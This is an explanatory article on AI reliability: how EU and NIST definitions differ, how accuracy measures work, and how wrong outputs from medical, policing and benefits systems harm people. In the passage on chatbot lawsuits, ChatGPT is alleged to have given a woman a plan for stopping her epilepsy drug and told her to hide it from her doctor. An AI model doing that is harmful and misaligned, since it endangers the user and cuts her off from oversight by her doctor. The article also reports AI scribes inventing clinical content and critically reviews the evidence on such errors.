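# Reliability as a requirement for trustworthy AI

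## What the reliability requirement asks of an AI system

In engineering, reliability is the ability of a product or system to do what its users require, without failing, for a stated time and under stated conditions. Engineers have long applied the idea to brakes, pumps and flight software. In recent years governments and standards bodies have extended it to artificial intelligence, as one of several properties a system needs before anyone has good grounds to trust it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a worldwide study of more than 80,000 people by the AI company Anthropic, in which respondents named unreliability (invented facts, errors and the work of checking for them) more often than any other concern about AI.

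In Europe the requirement goes back to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel the Commission set up in June 2018, wrote the guidelines. The panel published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. It held that trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust, and turned these ideas into seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. The guidelines are not legally binding, unlike the EU AI Act that followed.

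### The expert group's wording

Reliability belongs to the second requirement, technical robustness and safety, which also covers resilience to attack (by someone who corrupts the data a system learns from, for instance), a fallback plan for when something goes wrong, accuracy, and reproducibility. The panel considers a system reliable if it "works properly with a range of inputs and in a range of situations". Reproducibility is narrower and means that an AI experiment comes out the same way when someone repeats it under the same conditions.

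One of the panel's two reasons for wanting reliability is scrutiny. An inspector can look at only a small part of what a system does, and the findings apply to the rest only if the system behaves in much the same way there.

The other reason is to prevent unintended harm. A hospital's software can miss a broken bone, often because the image or patient is unlike those its makers had in mind. A system that copes with the full range of cases has fewer such accidents. The European Commission's summary of the guidelines goes further, calling the combination of a fallback plan, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility "the only way" to minimise and prevent unintentional harm. That is an overstatement, because a system can do exactly what its makers specified and still hurt someone if they specified the wrong thing.

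*The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, a checklist for developers and buyers published by the High-Level Expert Group on AI in July 2020, makes the reliability requirement more concrete. Its questions include whether low reliability could cause critical or damaging consequences, whether there is a process for monitoring if the system meets its goals, whether there are documented methods for verifying its reliability, whether the fallback plan has been tested, and what happens to results in which the system has little confidence. The group seems to have known that a reliable system can still make wrong decisions, since the glossary has an entry on ways to detect and correct those "taken by a perfectly functioning system". The checklist has no pass marks, and the group did not guarantee that a system which goes through it meets the seven requirements.

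The 2020 glossary also has a new definition of reliability. A reliable system now "behaves as expected, even for novel inputs", meaning inputs that played no part in its training or earlier tests. Taken literally, this is hard to prove, because an input is no longer novel once a tester has tried it. But a tester can draw a representative sample of the inputs the system will meet in use, keep it out of the training data, and infer from the results how the system will do on the rest. The less representative the sample is, the weaker this inference will be.

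### The engineering definition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework to help organisations manage AI risks, which it is now revising. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) takes its definition of reliability from *Trustworthiness* (2022), an international standards vocabulary numbered ISO/IEC TS 5723. Under that definition, an item is reliable if it can "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions".

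This wording is older than the debate about AI. ISO/IEC took it, with small changes, from a 2015 vocabulary for electrical engineers, and two notes came along with it. One concerns time: the interval can be in calendar time, operating cycles, distance run or whatever unit suits the item, but the unit "should always be clearly stated". The other note explains "given conditions", which include the mode of operation, the stress on the item, its environment and its maintenance. (The same vocabulary has a second definition of reliability, for cybersecurity, as consistent intended behaviour and results. It mentions neither time nor conditions.)

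The engineering definition of reliability requires someone to specify what performance users need, what counts as a failure, how long the system must go without one, and where and by whom it will be used. The 2019 European definition specifies none of this. It uses "properly" without stating the required performance or what counts as a failure, sets no limits on "a range", and doesn't mention time. A seller could claim reliability in the 2019 sense, and a dissatisfied buyer would find it very hard to prove the seller wrong.

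But the European wording is broader than the engineering one. The ISO/IEC definition allows a company to state its conditions as adult patients, one model of scanner and a specialist operator. Its product may then pass every test and still be of little use to a hospital that treats children, has old scanners and leaves a junior doctor to operate them at night. NIST's commentary narrows the gap a little. It refers to conditions "of expected use" and a period that can extend to the entire lifetime of the system, so a company following NIST cannot simply choose the conditions that suit it.

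The two definitions are reasonably compatible if the engineering one supplies the form and the European one determines which conditions to specify. Participants in a Singapore conference on AI reached a similar definition in SCAI's *Reliability & Trustworthiness*, where a reliable system is one that consistently meets a well-defined set of requirements, even in new or changing environments.

In 2023, European and American experts also made an official attempt to agree on one meaning. The first edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* set European and American definitions of 65 terms side by side. For reliability, the European column had the 2020 glossary's sentence about novel inputs. The American column had a statistical definition from the OECD, which is how close a first estimate comes to later estimates of the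 same quantity. The experts adopted the European sentence. They used TS 5723 for other terms, including robustness and safety, but its definition of reliability, which includes a time interval and stated conditions, does not appear in either column.

The European panel and NIST also rank reliability differently. The panel gave its seven requirements equal importance. In NIST's diagram, "valid and reliable" is the base on which the other characteristics rest (safe, secure and resilient, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, fair), and accountability and transparency run alongside them all. NIST describes the base as a necessary condition of trustworthiness. This seems right, because an explanation of a wrong answer, or a wrong answer that fully respects privacy, is of little use. But it does not follow that reliability comes first whenever two characteristics conflict. NIST leaves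 such trade-offs to the people who know the context, and adds that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristic.

### Accuracy, robustness, reproducibility, validity and reliability

People use "reliability" and "robustness" loosely, and the documents differ on which includes the other. The European panel places reliability under technical robustness. Rabanser and colleagues, who studied AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps on their own), instead treat robustness as one of four parts of reliability. The other three are consistency, predictability (whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail) and safety (how bad the failures are).

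A company sells a program that flags likely fractures in X-rays of injured wrists. Ten clinics use the program on equal numbers of images. It is correct on 90% of the images at each of nine clinics, but on only 50% at the tenth, which has an old scanner.

**Accuracy** is closeness to the true values or, as ISO/IEC add, to the values that people accept as true. The program's accuracy over all ten clinics is 86%, but a buyer can't tell from this figure alone that something is badly wrong at one of them. NIST recommends test sets that represent the conditions of expected use, and mentions breaking the results down by segment of the data. Here a breakdown by clinic would be enough to reveal the problem. Accepted values can also be wrong. If the company took a radiologist's report as the truth, and the radiologist overlooked some hairline fractures, the test would count the program as correct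 when it overlooked them too.

**Robustness** is the ability to maintain the same level of performance when circumstances vary. The program is not robust, because its accuracy falls by 40 percentage points when the scanner changes. A program that was right 60% of the time at every clinic would be robust, but too inaccurate for any clinic to buy. An earlier ISO/IEC standard referred to maintaining performance under "any" circumstances, which ISO/IEC relaxed to "a variety of" circumstances in 2022. NIST warns that robustness can also conflict with accuracy. The company might have to lose one or two points at the nine modern clinics to gain thirty at the old one.

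**Reproducibility** means showing the same behaviour when someone repeats a test under the same conditions, whether or not that behaviour is correct. If a doctor submits the same image a hundred times and the program misses the same fracture each time, its behaviour is completely reproducible, but the patient is no better off. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by running each task several times, working out the share of successes p, and scoring the task as (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds (p = 1) and one that always fails (p = 0) both score 1, while an agent that succeeds exactly half the time gets the lowest score, 0. Consistency in this sense is still useful, because people can plan around a failure that they know will come.

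**Validity** depends on the intended use. NIST, following another ISO standard, defines validation as confirmation, by objective evidence, that a product fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. Say the tenth clinic gets a new scanner and the program now flags fractures well everywhere. One clinic then starts using the flags to decide which patients need an operation, although many fractures heal in a cast. The program still finds fractures as accurately as before, but nobody has any evidence that it is valid for choosing patients for surgery.

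**Reliability** is judged against a requirement, over a period and under given conditions. Suppose a contract requires the program to be right about at least 85% of images at each clinic, in every month for two years, using the scanners the clinics own. The program as first described would fail this requirement in the first month. If the contract required only 85% overall, the same program would meet it with 86%, even though it does no better than chance for patients at the tenth clinic. The company could also deal with the problem honestly by excluding the old scanner in writing and making sure the tenth clinic does not use the program. The program may then be reliable for the other nine.

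A single round of tests cannot show whether an AI system will be reliable over two years of use. According to *Reliability*, an entry in the handbook of the European research project TAILOR, reliability differs from robustness because it concerns performance over time. For example, a clinic's program can pass every test in January and make errors in October, after the clinic has changed its machines or started seeing different patients.

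Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. They also point out that an agent that always fails on the same known tasks can have the same average success rate as one that fails at random. The wrist program fails in the first way, so excluding one scanner would help. If it failed at random, there would be no particular group of cases to exclude.

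### The basic measures, on 100 cases

A 90% accuracy rate doesn't distinguish between the program's two kinds of error, missing a fracture and flagging a healthy wrist. Of 100 patients at one of the nine modern clinics, for example, 20 might have a fracture.

| | Fracture | No fracture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 76 | 82 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The program is right in 14 + 76 = 90 cases, so its accuracy is 90%. The other measures come from the rows and columns.

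- The **base rate** is the share of cases in which the event really occurs: 20 out of 100, or 20%.
- **Sensitivity**, also called recall, is the share of real cases that the program flags: 14 out of 20, or 70%.
- **Specificity** is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone: 76 out of 80, or 95%.
- **Positive predictive value**, also called precision, is the share of flagged cases that are real: 14 out of 18, or 78%.

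A program that flagged nobody would have an accuracy of 80% here and a sensitivity of zero. Because of cases like this, the High-Level Expert Group on AI added a footnote to its checklist, noting that accuracy might not be the most appropriate measure and that developers could also monitor false positives and false negatives.

If the same program, with the same sensitivity and specificity, moves to a place where only 2% of patients have a wrist fracture, its positive predictive value falls from 78% to 22%. Among 1,000 patients there, it flags 14 of the 20 with fractures and 5% of the 980 without, or 49, so only 14 of its 63 flags are correct. Its accuracy rises to 94.5%, but flagging nobody would score 98%. Anyone who reads a positive predictive value therefore needs to know the base rate behind it and whether their own patients have the same one.

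All these figures also depend on the threshold the company chooses. Programs of this kind usually produce a score, say between 0 and 1, and flag everything above the threshold. With a lower threshold, the program catches more fractures but also raises more false alarms. The **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen real case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. The 20 fractures and 80 sound wrists in the table make 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs. If the fractured wrist has the higher score in 1,440 of them, the AUROC is 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Rabanser and colleagues count pairs in the same way to see whether an agent is more confident on tasks where it succeeds than on tasks where it fails.

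The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score leaves it unchanged, even though a doctor would read a score of 0.4 very differently from 0.8. A high AUROC therefore does not mean that the scores are calibrated, meaning that outcomes given a probability of 80% occur 80% of the time. It also does not measure how many fractures the program misses at the threshold a clinic uses.

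*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome against two tests. A good measure should give its best expected value to a model that states the correct probabilities, and it should either be purely statistical or take proper account of how serious the different mistakes are. Seventeen measures pass both tests, and fourteen pass one. Only F1, a kind of average of sensitivity and positive predictive value, fails both. The European checklist's footnote about accuracy suggests F1 as one of the remedies. F1 is 0.74 in the table, and it would be the same whether the program had correctly passed 76 sound wrists or 76,000. The footnote's warning about accuracy still holds, but a developer who follows it should look at sensitivity and specificity separately.

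### Why learned systems are hard to specify

A payroll programmer can write down the rule for overtime before writing any code, and a tester can check the code against it. Nobody can write such a rule for identifying a wrist fracture from the brightness of pixels. Instead, developers collect thousands of images that doctors have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The second edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* defines machine learning in this way, as learning a task from data without explicit programming for it. The program's behaviour is thus inferred from examples, and many different methods may fit them. Suppose most of the fractures in the collection came from a hospital that prints a small letter in the corner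 of its films. A program that detects the letter may then fit the examples about as well as one that detects the fracture, and no person chose between the two. Reading the code will not show which one the company has built. The first edition reprints, under "opacity", a European description which says that one can sometimes test such an algorithm by its effects without understanding how it achieves them. A requirement for a learned system therefore has to specify results: how many fractures it may miss, in which patients, on which machines and over what period.

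## How a wrong prediction harms patients

A wrong prediction harms a patient only when someone acts on it, or fails to act because of it, and the resulting treatment or delay causes an injury. People usually have a few chances to notice the error before that happens. How many errors a hospital can tolerate depends a good deal on those chances, which accuracy figures don't measure.

### A missed case

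The wrist program misses 6 of the 20 fractures among 100 patients. Suppose one of the six is a crack in the scaphoid, a small bone near the base of the thumb. The program doesn't flag the image, and a junior doctor on the night shift also misses the crack and sends the patient home with painkillers instead of a cast. Because the scaphoid has a poor blood supply, the crack may never heal, and the patient could have arthritis in the wrist some years later.

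Several people could have prevented the harm from the missed fracture. The doctor could have seen the crack, a radiologist could have read the image again in the morning, or the patient could have come back after a week because the wrist still hurt. If the doctor catches half of the program's misses and the radiologist catches half of the rest, only one or two of every six missed fractures remain undetected.

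That calculation is too optimistic because it treats the checks as independent. Faint cracks are hard for anyone to see, so the program and the doctor will tend to miss the same ones. A doctor who knows that the program found nothing may also look less carefully. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026) reports an experiment in which 19 surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong AI suggestions about where to cut.

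### A false alarm

The program also flags 4 of the 80 healthy wrists. A doctor who trusts the flag may put a healthy arm in a cast for six weeks, and the patient may lose a month's wages. A false alarm for cancer can lead to surgery or chemotherapy, which can injure the patient as badly as a missed case would.

Overtreatment is hard to recognise afterwards. If a doctor puts a cast on an unbroken wrist, the wrist is fine when the cast comes off, as the doctor would expect after a real fracture had healed. Patients with a missed fracture often come back in pain, but patients given a needless cast do not. A hospital that learns about errors from complaints will therefore hear mostly about missed fractures.

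False alarms can also make staff less likely to check later alarms. Where fractures are rare, most of the program's flags are wrong, and a doctor who has checked a dozen for nothing may start to dismiss them without looking. The same can happen on a ward where software keeps warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If staff then ignore a correct flag, the case still counts as a success in the program's sensitivity figure, although the patient is no better off than if the program had missed it.

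There is a little evidence on how patients respond to an alarm. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, reviewed studies of triage tools, which sort patients by how urgently they need care. In a Dutch study, 60% of the users whose app had overestimated the urgency of their problem intended to follow its advice. In an American study of a Covid-19 tool, 53% of the patients it rated as emergencies did not visit an emergency department in the next 48 hours. Some of those alarms were probably false and others were probably ignored, but attendance figures can't show which.

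### What makes an error serious

Many errors delay the patient by an hour or lead to a repeat test. An error is far more serious when nobody can undo its effects. A doctor can often correct a wrong prescription the next day without lasting damage, but no one can restore brain tissue lost because a stroke was treated too late. An evaluation that counts each of these as one error does not measure this difference in harm.

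A wrong prediction is also worse if the patient cannot detect the error. Someone whose wrist still hurts after a program has cleared it has some reason to doubt the program's result. A woman whose mammogram was wrongly cleared may feel well, and a patient whose record contains a false drug allergy has probably never read the record. People ask a chatbot whether they need to go to a hospital because they don't know, and if they are alone, nobody else can check the answer.

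Finally, a program can repeat an error at every hospital that runs it, whereas a radiologist's blind spot harms only that radiologist's patients, and colleagues will have different blind spots. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* describes a test of a symptom checker on cases based on past triage failures. Of 390 results, 91% had the right urgency by the guideline the testers used, and all 25 that were too low came from four cases. Two of those cases described a child with abnormal thirst or urination, which can be a sign of diabetes, and the result was too low in all seven runs of each. A family with such a child would gain nothing by trying again or by asking another clinic that uses the same tool. However, a developer who finds a fault like this can correct it for everyone at once, which is impossible with thousands of individual doctors.

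### Chatbots that judge urgency

In January 2026 the AI company OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for health questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases. Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family had played the symptoms down. The chatbot chose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department now, and three doctors had set the correct level for each case. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

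That percentage comes from only four of the cases, which cover asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and the chatbot didn't underestimate the urgency in any of its 128 responses. Pooling the two sets lowers the rate to 33 in 192, or 17%. Neither figure is the rate among real users, which depends on the emergencies they ask about.

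*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the 60 cases. On the same four emergencies, the models' answers were not urgent enough 17% of the time with the original question format. The share rose to 50% when the researchers put the cases into a patient's own words and let the models answer in prose, but was 21% when they asked for a single letter in reply to the same messages. All the prose answers that were not urgent enough advised same-day care, often with instructions to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. The scale had no same-day level, so these answers were recorded as "24 to 48 hours". A doctor who checked a sample also doubted that the asthma case was necessarily an emergency.

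Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so their results don't show that it identifies emergencies reliably. But the results are a good reason not to quote 52% as the share of emergencies that the service misses.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also report a finding that is harder to dispute. A 27-year-old man wrote that he had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis helpline appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only his symptoms and history, but in none when it also contained normal laboratory results. This is a clear failure of robustness, because normal blood tests do not make a suicidal patient safer.

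When chatbots misjudge psychiatric cases, they seem mostly to overstate the urgency. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 written cases and found that 763 of 786 wrong answers were too urgent. The chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergencies too low (5.5%, though the data are compatible with 1.8% to 15.9%). They reported high confidence in all 23, but also in 96% of all the answers for which they gave a confidence rating, so a user could learn almost nothing from their stated confidence. *Large language models for late-life depression* found that the share of responses that were not urgent enough varied by product, from 10% for ChatGPT to 22% for Doubao, a Chinese chatbot.

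### Invented text in medical records

AI scribes are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. An error in a note can harm the patient much later, if it stays in the record and another doctor relies on it.

In Ontario, evaluators tested AI scribes from 20 vendors on two simulated consultations, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). Nine vendors' scribes invented content, such as blood tests that nobody had mentioned, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) reports. The province approved all 20 vendors anyway. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) concludes that the public bodies responsible had not evaluated the systems adequately. These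 figures count vendors, and the proportion of a vendor's notes that contain errors could be much lower or higher. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, points out that the figures also describe products in use up to summer 2025.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot in 2024 at a Californian health system, in which 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. The doctors found that 11.5% of the rated notes had invented content and 5.3% had an error of some kind that could do serious harm if uncorrected. One draft had an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes.

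Whether such an error gets into the record depends on how carefully the doctor reads the draft. Doctors left 143 (15%) of the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied editing data unedited. If they did so regardless of what was in the notes, about 60 of all 7,545 notes (0.8%) would contain a serious error and be left unedited. The true number of notes with uncorrected serious errors may be lower, since doctors presumably fix dangerous errors they notice, or higher, since they can edit one line of a note and overlook another. The study did not track what happened to the patients.

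Error rates can be much lower per sentence than per note. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues, who checked 12,999 sentences in AI-written notes and found that 1.47% were invented. They judged 44% of the invented sentences significant enough to affect diagnosis or care. At that 1.47% rate, a 20-sentence note has about a one-in-four chance of containing at least one invented sentence, if they occur at random.

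Content invented by an AI scribe is probably most dangerous when it is plausible. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe that turned the drug nebivolol into the Dutch for "patient reports no fun", an error any reader would notice. The heart specialists using it also caught a draft line advising a patient to continue chemotherapy. That advice was not theirs to give, but a hurried colleague might have believed it. In a trial described in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen invented content, including drug allergies. The heart specialists still valued their scribe, which cut documentation time by about 30% per visit.

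### Recorded injuries

The numbers above count errors, mostly on written or simulated cases. Researchers have documented very little actual injury, partly because few have looked for it. Alamoudi and colleagues searched for studies of AI triage in primary care with real patients, published from 2015 to late 2025, and found four. All four concerned rule-based tools, not machine learning or chatbots, and none systematically assessed adverse events.

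*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News, examined TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the roughly three years before TruDi's maker added machine learning in 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries. Since then it has received at least 100. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured, two of whom had strokes after damage to an artery.

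The rise from eight reports to 100 is worrying, but it doesn't show that the AI caused any of the injuries. The reports are unconfirmed, several can describe the same incident, and the FDA doesn't intend them to be used to determine causes. Without the number of operations in each period, nobody can calculate how often problems were reported per operation. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link.

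The evidence on chatbots comes mostly from lawsuits. *Don't tell the doctor* (ynet, 2026, in Hebrew) reports on a suit against OpenAI over the death of a 31-year-old engineer from Seattle. Her parents say she followed a plan from ChatGPT for coming off her epilepsy drug, and that the chatbot told her to hide the plan from her doctor and to carry on when she had seizures. OpenAI says newer versions are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention. A Florida man's suit, covered in CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, also blames the chatbot's medical advice. No court has established either account. If the parents are right, the chatbot gave their daughter dangerous advice and told her to hide it from the person most likely to recognise the danger.

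ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026, which may lead to better records (Mariah Taylor, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, 2026). Until hospitals report such errors routinely, a low count of injuries is weak evidence that AI is safe.

### Comparison with current care

Doctors and nurses make mistakes too, and a hospital that rejects a program because it errs will keep the errors it already has. The right comparison is with the care that patients would otherwise get. For some people that is very little: Girish Nadkarni, the senior author of the ChatGPT Health test, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that "the need for these tools is real" because access to healthcare is limited. (OpenAI says the service is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.)

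Existing services also miss emergencies. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini advised going to hospital in all five emergency cases, while NHS 111, the British health service's online checker, did so in four. For the fifth, a sudden rise in eye pressure that can cause blindness, NHS 111 advised a call with a nurse, who might well have caught the problem. Five cases are far too few to rank the three tools. The correct answer can also be uncertain. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time on average.

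Much stronger evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial. From April 2021 to December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. According to Lund University, the program used in the AI group scored each mammogram for risk, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

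The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. These cancers occurred in real patients who had been given an all-clear. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

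| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening missed almost 20% of cancers, compared with 26% for two radiologists without AI. A buyer who heard only the first figure might well turn the AI down. Specificity was the same in both groups, so the higher sensitivity did not bring more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial, summarised in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), showed that AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

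The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, and they did. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Because that range includes 1, the trial did not show that AI lowers the rate.

The higher sensitivity may also harm some patients. The published rates imply that screening with AI found roughly 75 more cancers than screening without it, while there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the others would presumably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may help. But some may grow so slowly that they would never have troubled the woman, and treating those would harm her without helping her. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the place where they began, which are more often harmless. This is somewhat reassuring,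 but two years is too short to settle the matter. Because a radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, MASAI also doesn't show that the program would be safe on its own.

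## How a wrong prediction harms people in policing, courts and public benefits

When officials in policing or public benefits act on a program's wrong output, they treat the affected person as a suspect or a debtor. That person may be the only one with a strong reason to look for the mistake. In medicine, by contrast, a doctor who doubts a program's result can order another test, and the patient usually wants it too.

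The mistake is hard for the people affected to find. They may have to prove that they were not at a certain bank two years ago, or that they earned nothing in a certain fortnight, without knowing which data or formula led to the accusation. In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence because the court had considered his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The company kept its formula secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could check the calculation. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016 but required written warnings about the limits of such scores.

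Officials often don't learn whether they were right. A doctor may discover a missed fracture because the patient is still in pain, but if a judge detains someone because of a high risk score, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed a crime if released.

### Arrests after a false face match

Face recognition programs use a neural network trained on many photographs to turn each face into a list of numbers. They then rank the faces in a database by how close their numbers are to the suspect's. The top result is only the most similar face in the database, so if the suspect's picture isn't there, someone else will rank first.

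In August 2024 police arrested Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. A sheriff's employee had run grainy surveillance photos through a face-recognition program, which returned a 93 percent match, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. That score measures how similar two faces look, not the probability that they belong to the same person, and a large database may contain several people who resemble the suspect about as closely.

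A restaurant employee then picked Dillon's photo out of a lineup, which seemed to confirm the match. According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), police did not tell the court that another employee had described the suspect as a "regular", or that a search of number-plate cameras had found no trace of Dillon's car nearby. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. By then he had borrowed money and pledged his truck to pay for bail, and his mugshot is still online. (The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, represents Dillon in his lawsuit, so this is his side of the case.)

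The lineup added much less evidence than it seemed to, because the facial recognition program had searched for a face like the culprit's, and police then showed a witness that face among photos that resembled the culprit less. A witness will naturally choose the lookalike. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, Yu and Wessler count at least seven people whom police arrested after such a lineup.

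A match can also seem more certain as people pass it on. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail for bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had emailed the suspect's picture to a national list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a search and replied with her name. The investigator told police in one county that face recognition had identified her. Police in two other counties heard only that she had been "recognized" and was a suspect in the first county's case. Yu and Wessler describe how one search by an unknown person became three investigations that appeared to support each other.

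Simple checks could have prevented several of these arrests. In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was looking after four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Police in Fargo, North Dakota, wanted her for bank fraud. FOX 35 Orlando's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case* reports that an officer had compared the match with her social media and judged it good enough. She spent nearly six months in jail, although her bank records placed her more than 1,200 miles away at the time of the fraud, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification*. In another case, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months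 pregnant, even though surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

In June 2026 the ACLU knew of 15 people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a false face recognition match. The true number is at least one higher if Alain Vizcay Osorio's account is right. He sued a detective in Kentucky, a state that isn't on the ACLU's list, after prosecutors dropped the charges because he showed that he wasn't at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge allowed the suit to continue in November 2026, holding that an uncorroborated AI conclusion can't justify an arrest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gave a lower count of "at least nine" wrongful arrests in March 2026.

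These counts don't give a failure rate, because nobody has published the number of searches. That number may be very large, so 15 or 16 arrests since 2019 could mean that the error is rare. But the cases became public mostly through lawsuits and journalists, and police rarely disclose that they used a match, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Rise in false digital arrests undermines trust in the rule of law*. A defendant who never hears about the search can't challenge it, and one who pleads guilty to avoid a longer sentence won't be counted.

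Most of the people known to have been wrongfully arrested after a false facial recognition match are Black. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that most algorithms have shown bias in NIST's tests, although the differences between groups are now very small for the best ones. Better software should reduce false matches, but officers may still fail to check a suspect's alibi. Since a settlement in 2024, Detroit police can no longer request a warrant based only on a match and a photo lineup. The OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026) reports that the city's facial recognition searches have fallen by 91% since 2023.

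Dropping the charges does not undo the damage. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a man who lost $45,000 and whom a court order separated from his daughter. A judge ordered officials to erase the case, but a police report remained.

### Michigan's fraud accusations

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a $47 million computer system that checked benefit claims and identified fraud. MiDAS applied fixed rules and did not learn from data. Until August 2015 it could accuse a person of fraud without any official looking at the case.

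The system flagged 53,633 cases. The state later reviewed some of them and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The positive predictive value, the measure used for the wrist program, was therefore 7% in those cases. Because more than 20,000 people had faced a false accusation, the review must have covered roughly 22,000 cases. The error rate in the other 31,000 or so may have been different. Bridge Michigan reports a higher figure of 40,000 people who had valid claims but were flagged for improper payments.

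One cause was a fault in importing data. According to records in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, MiDAS often lacked the information it needed to establish fraud and accused people anyway. Another cause, according to claimants who sued in federal court, was that the system took the quarterly earnings employers reported and spread them evenly over every week of the quarter. Someone who worked for six weeks and then truthfully claimed benefits for the other seven would appear to have hidden income in all seven.

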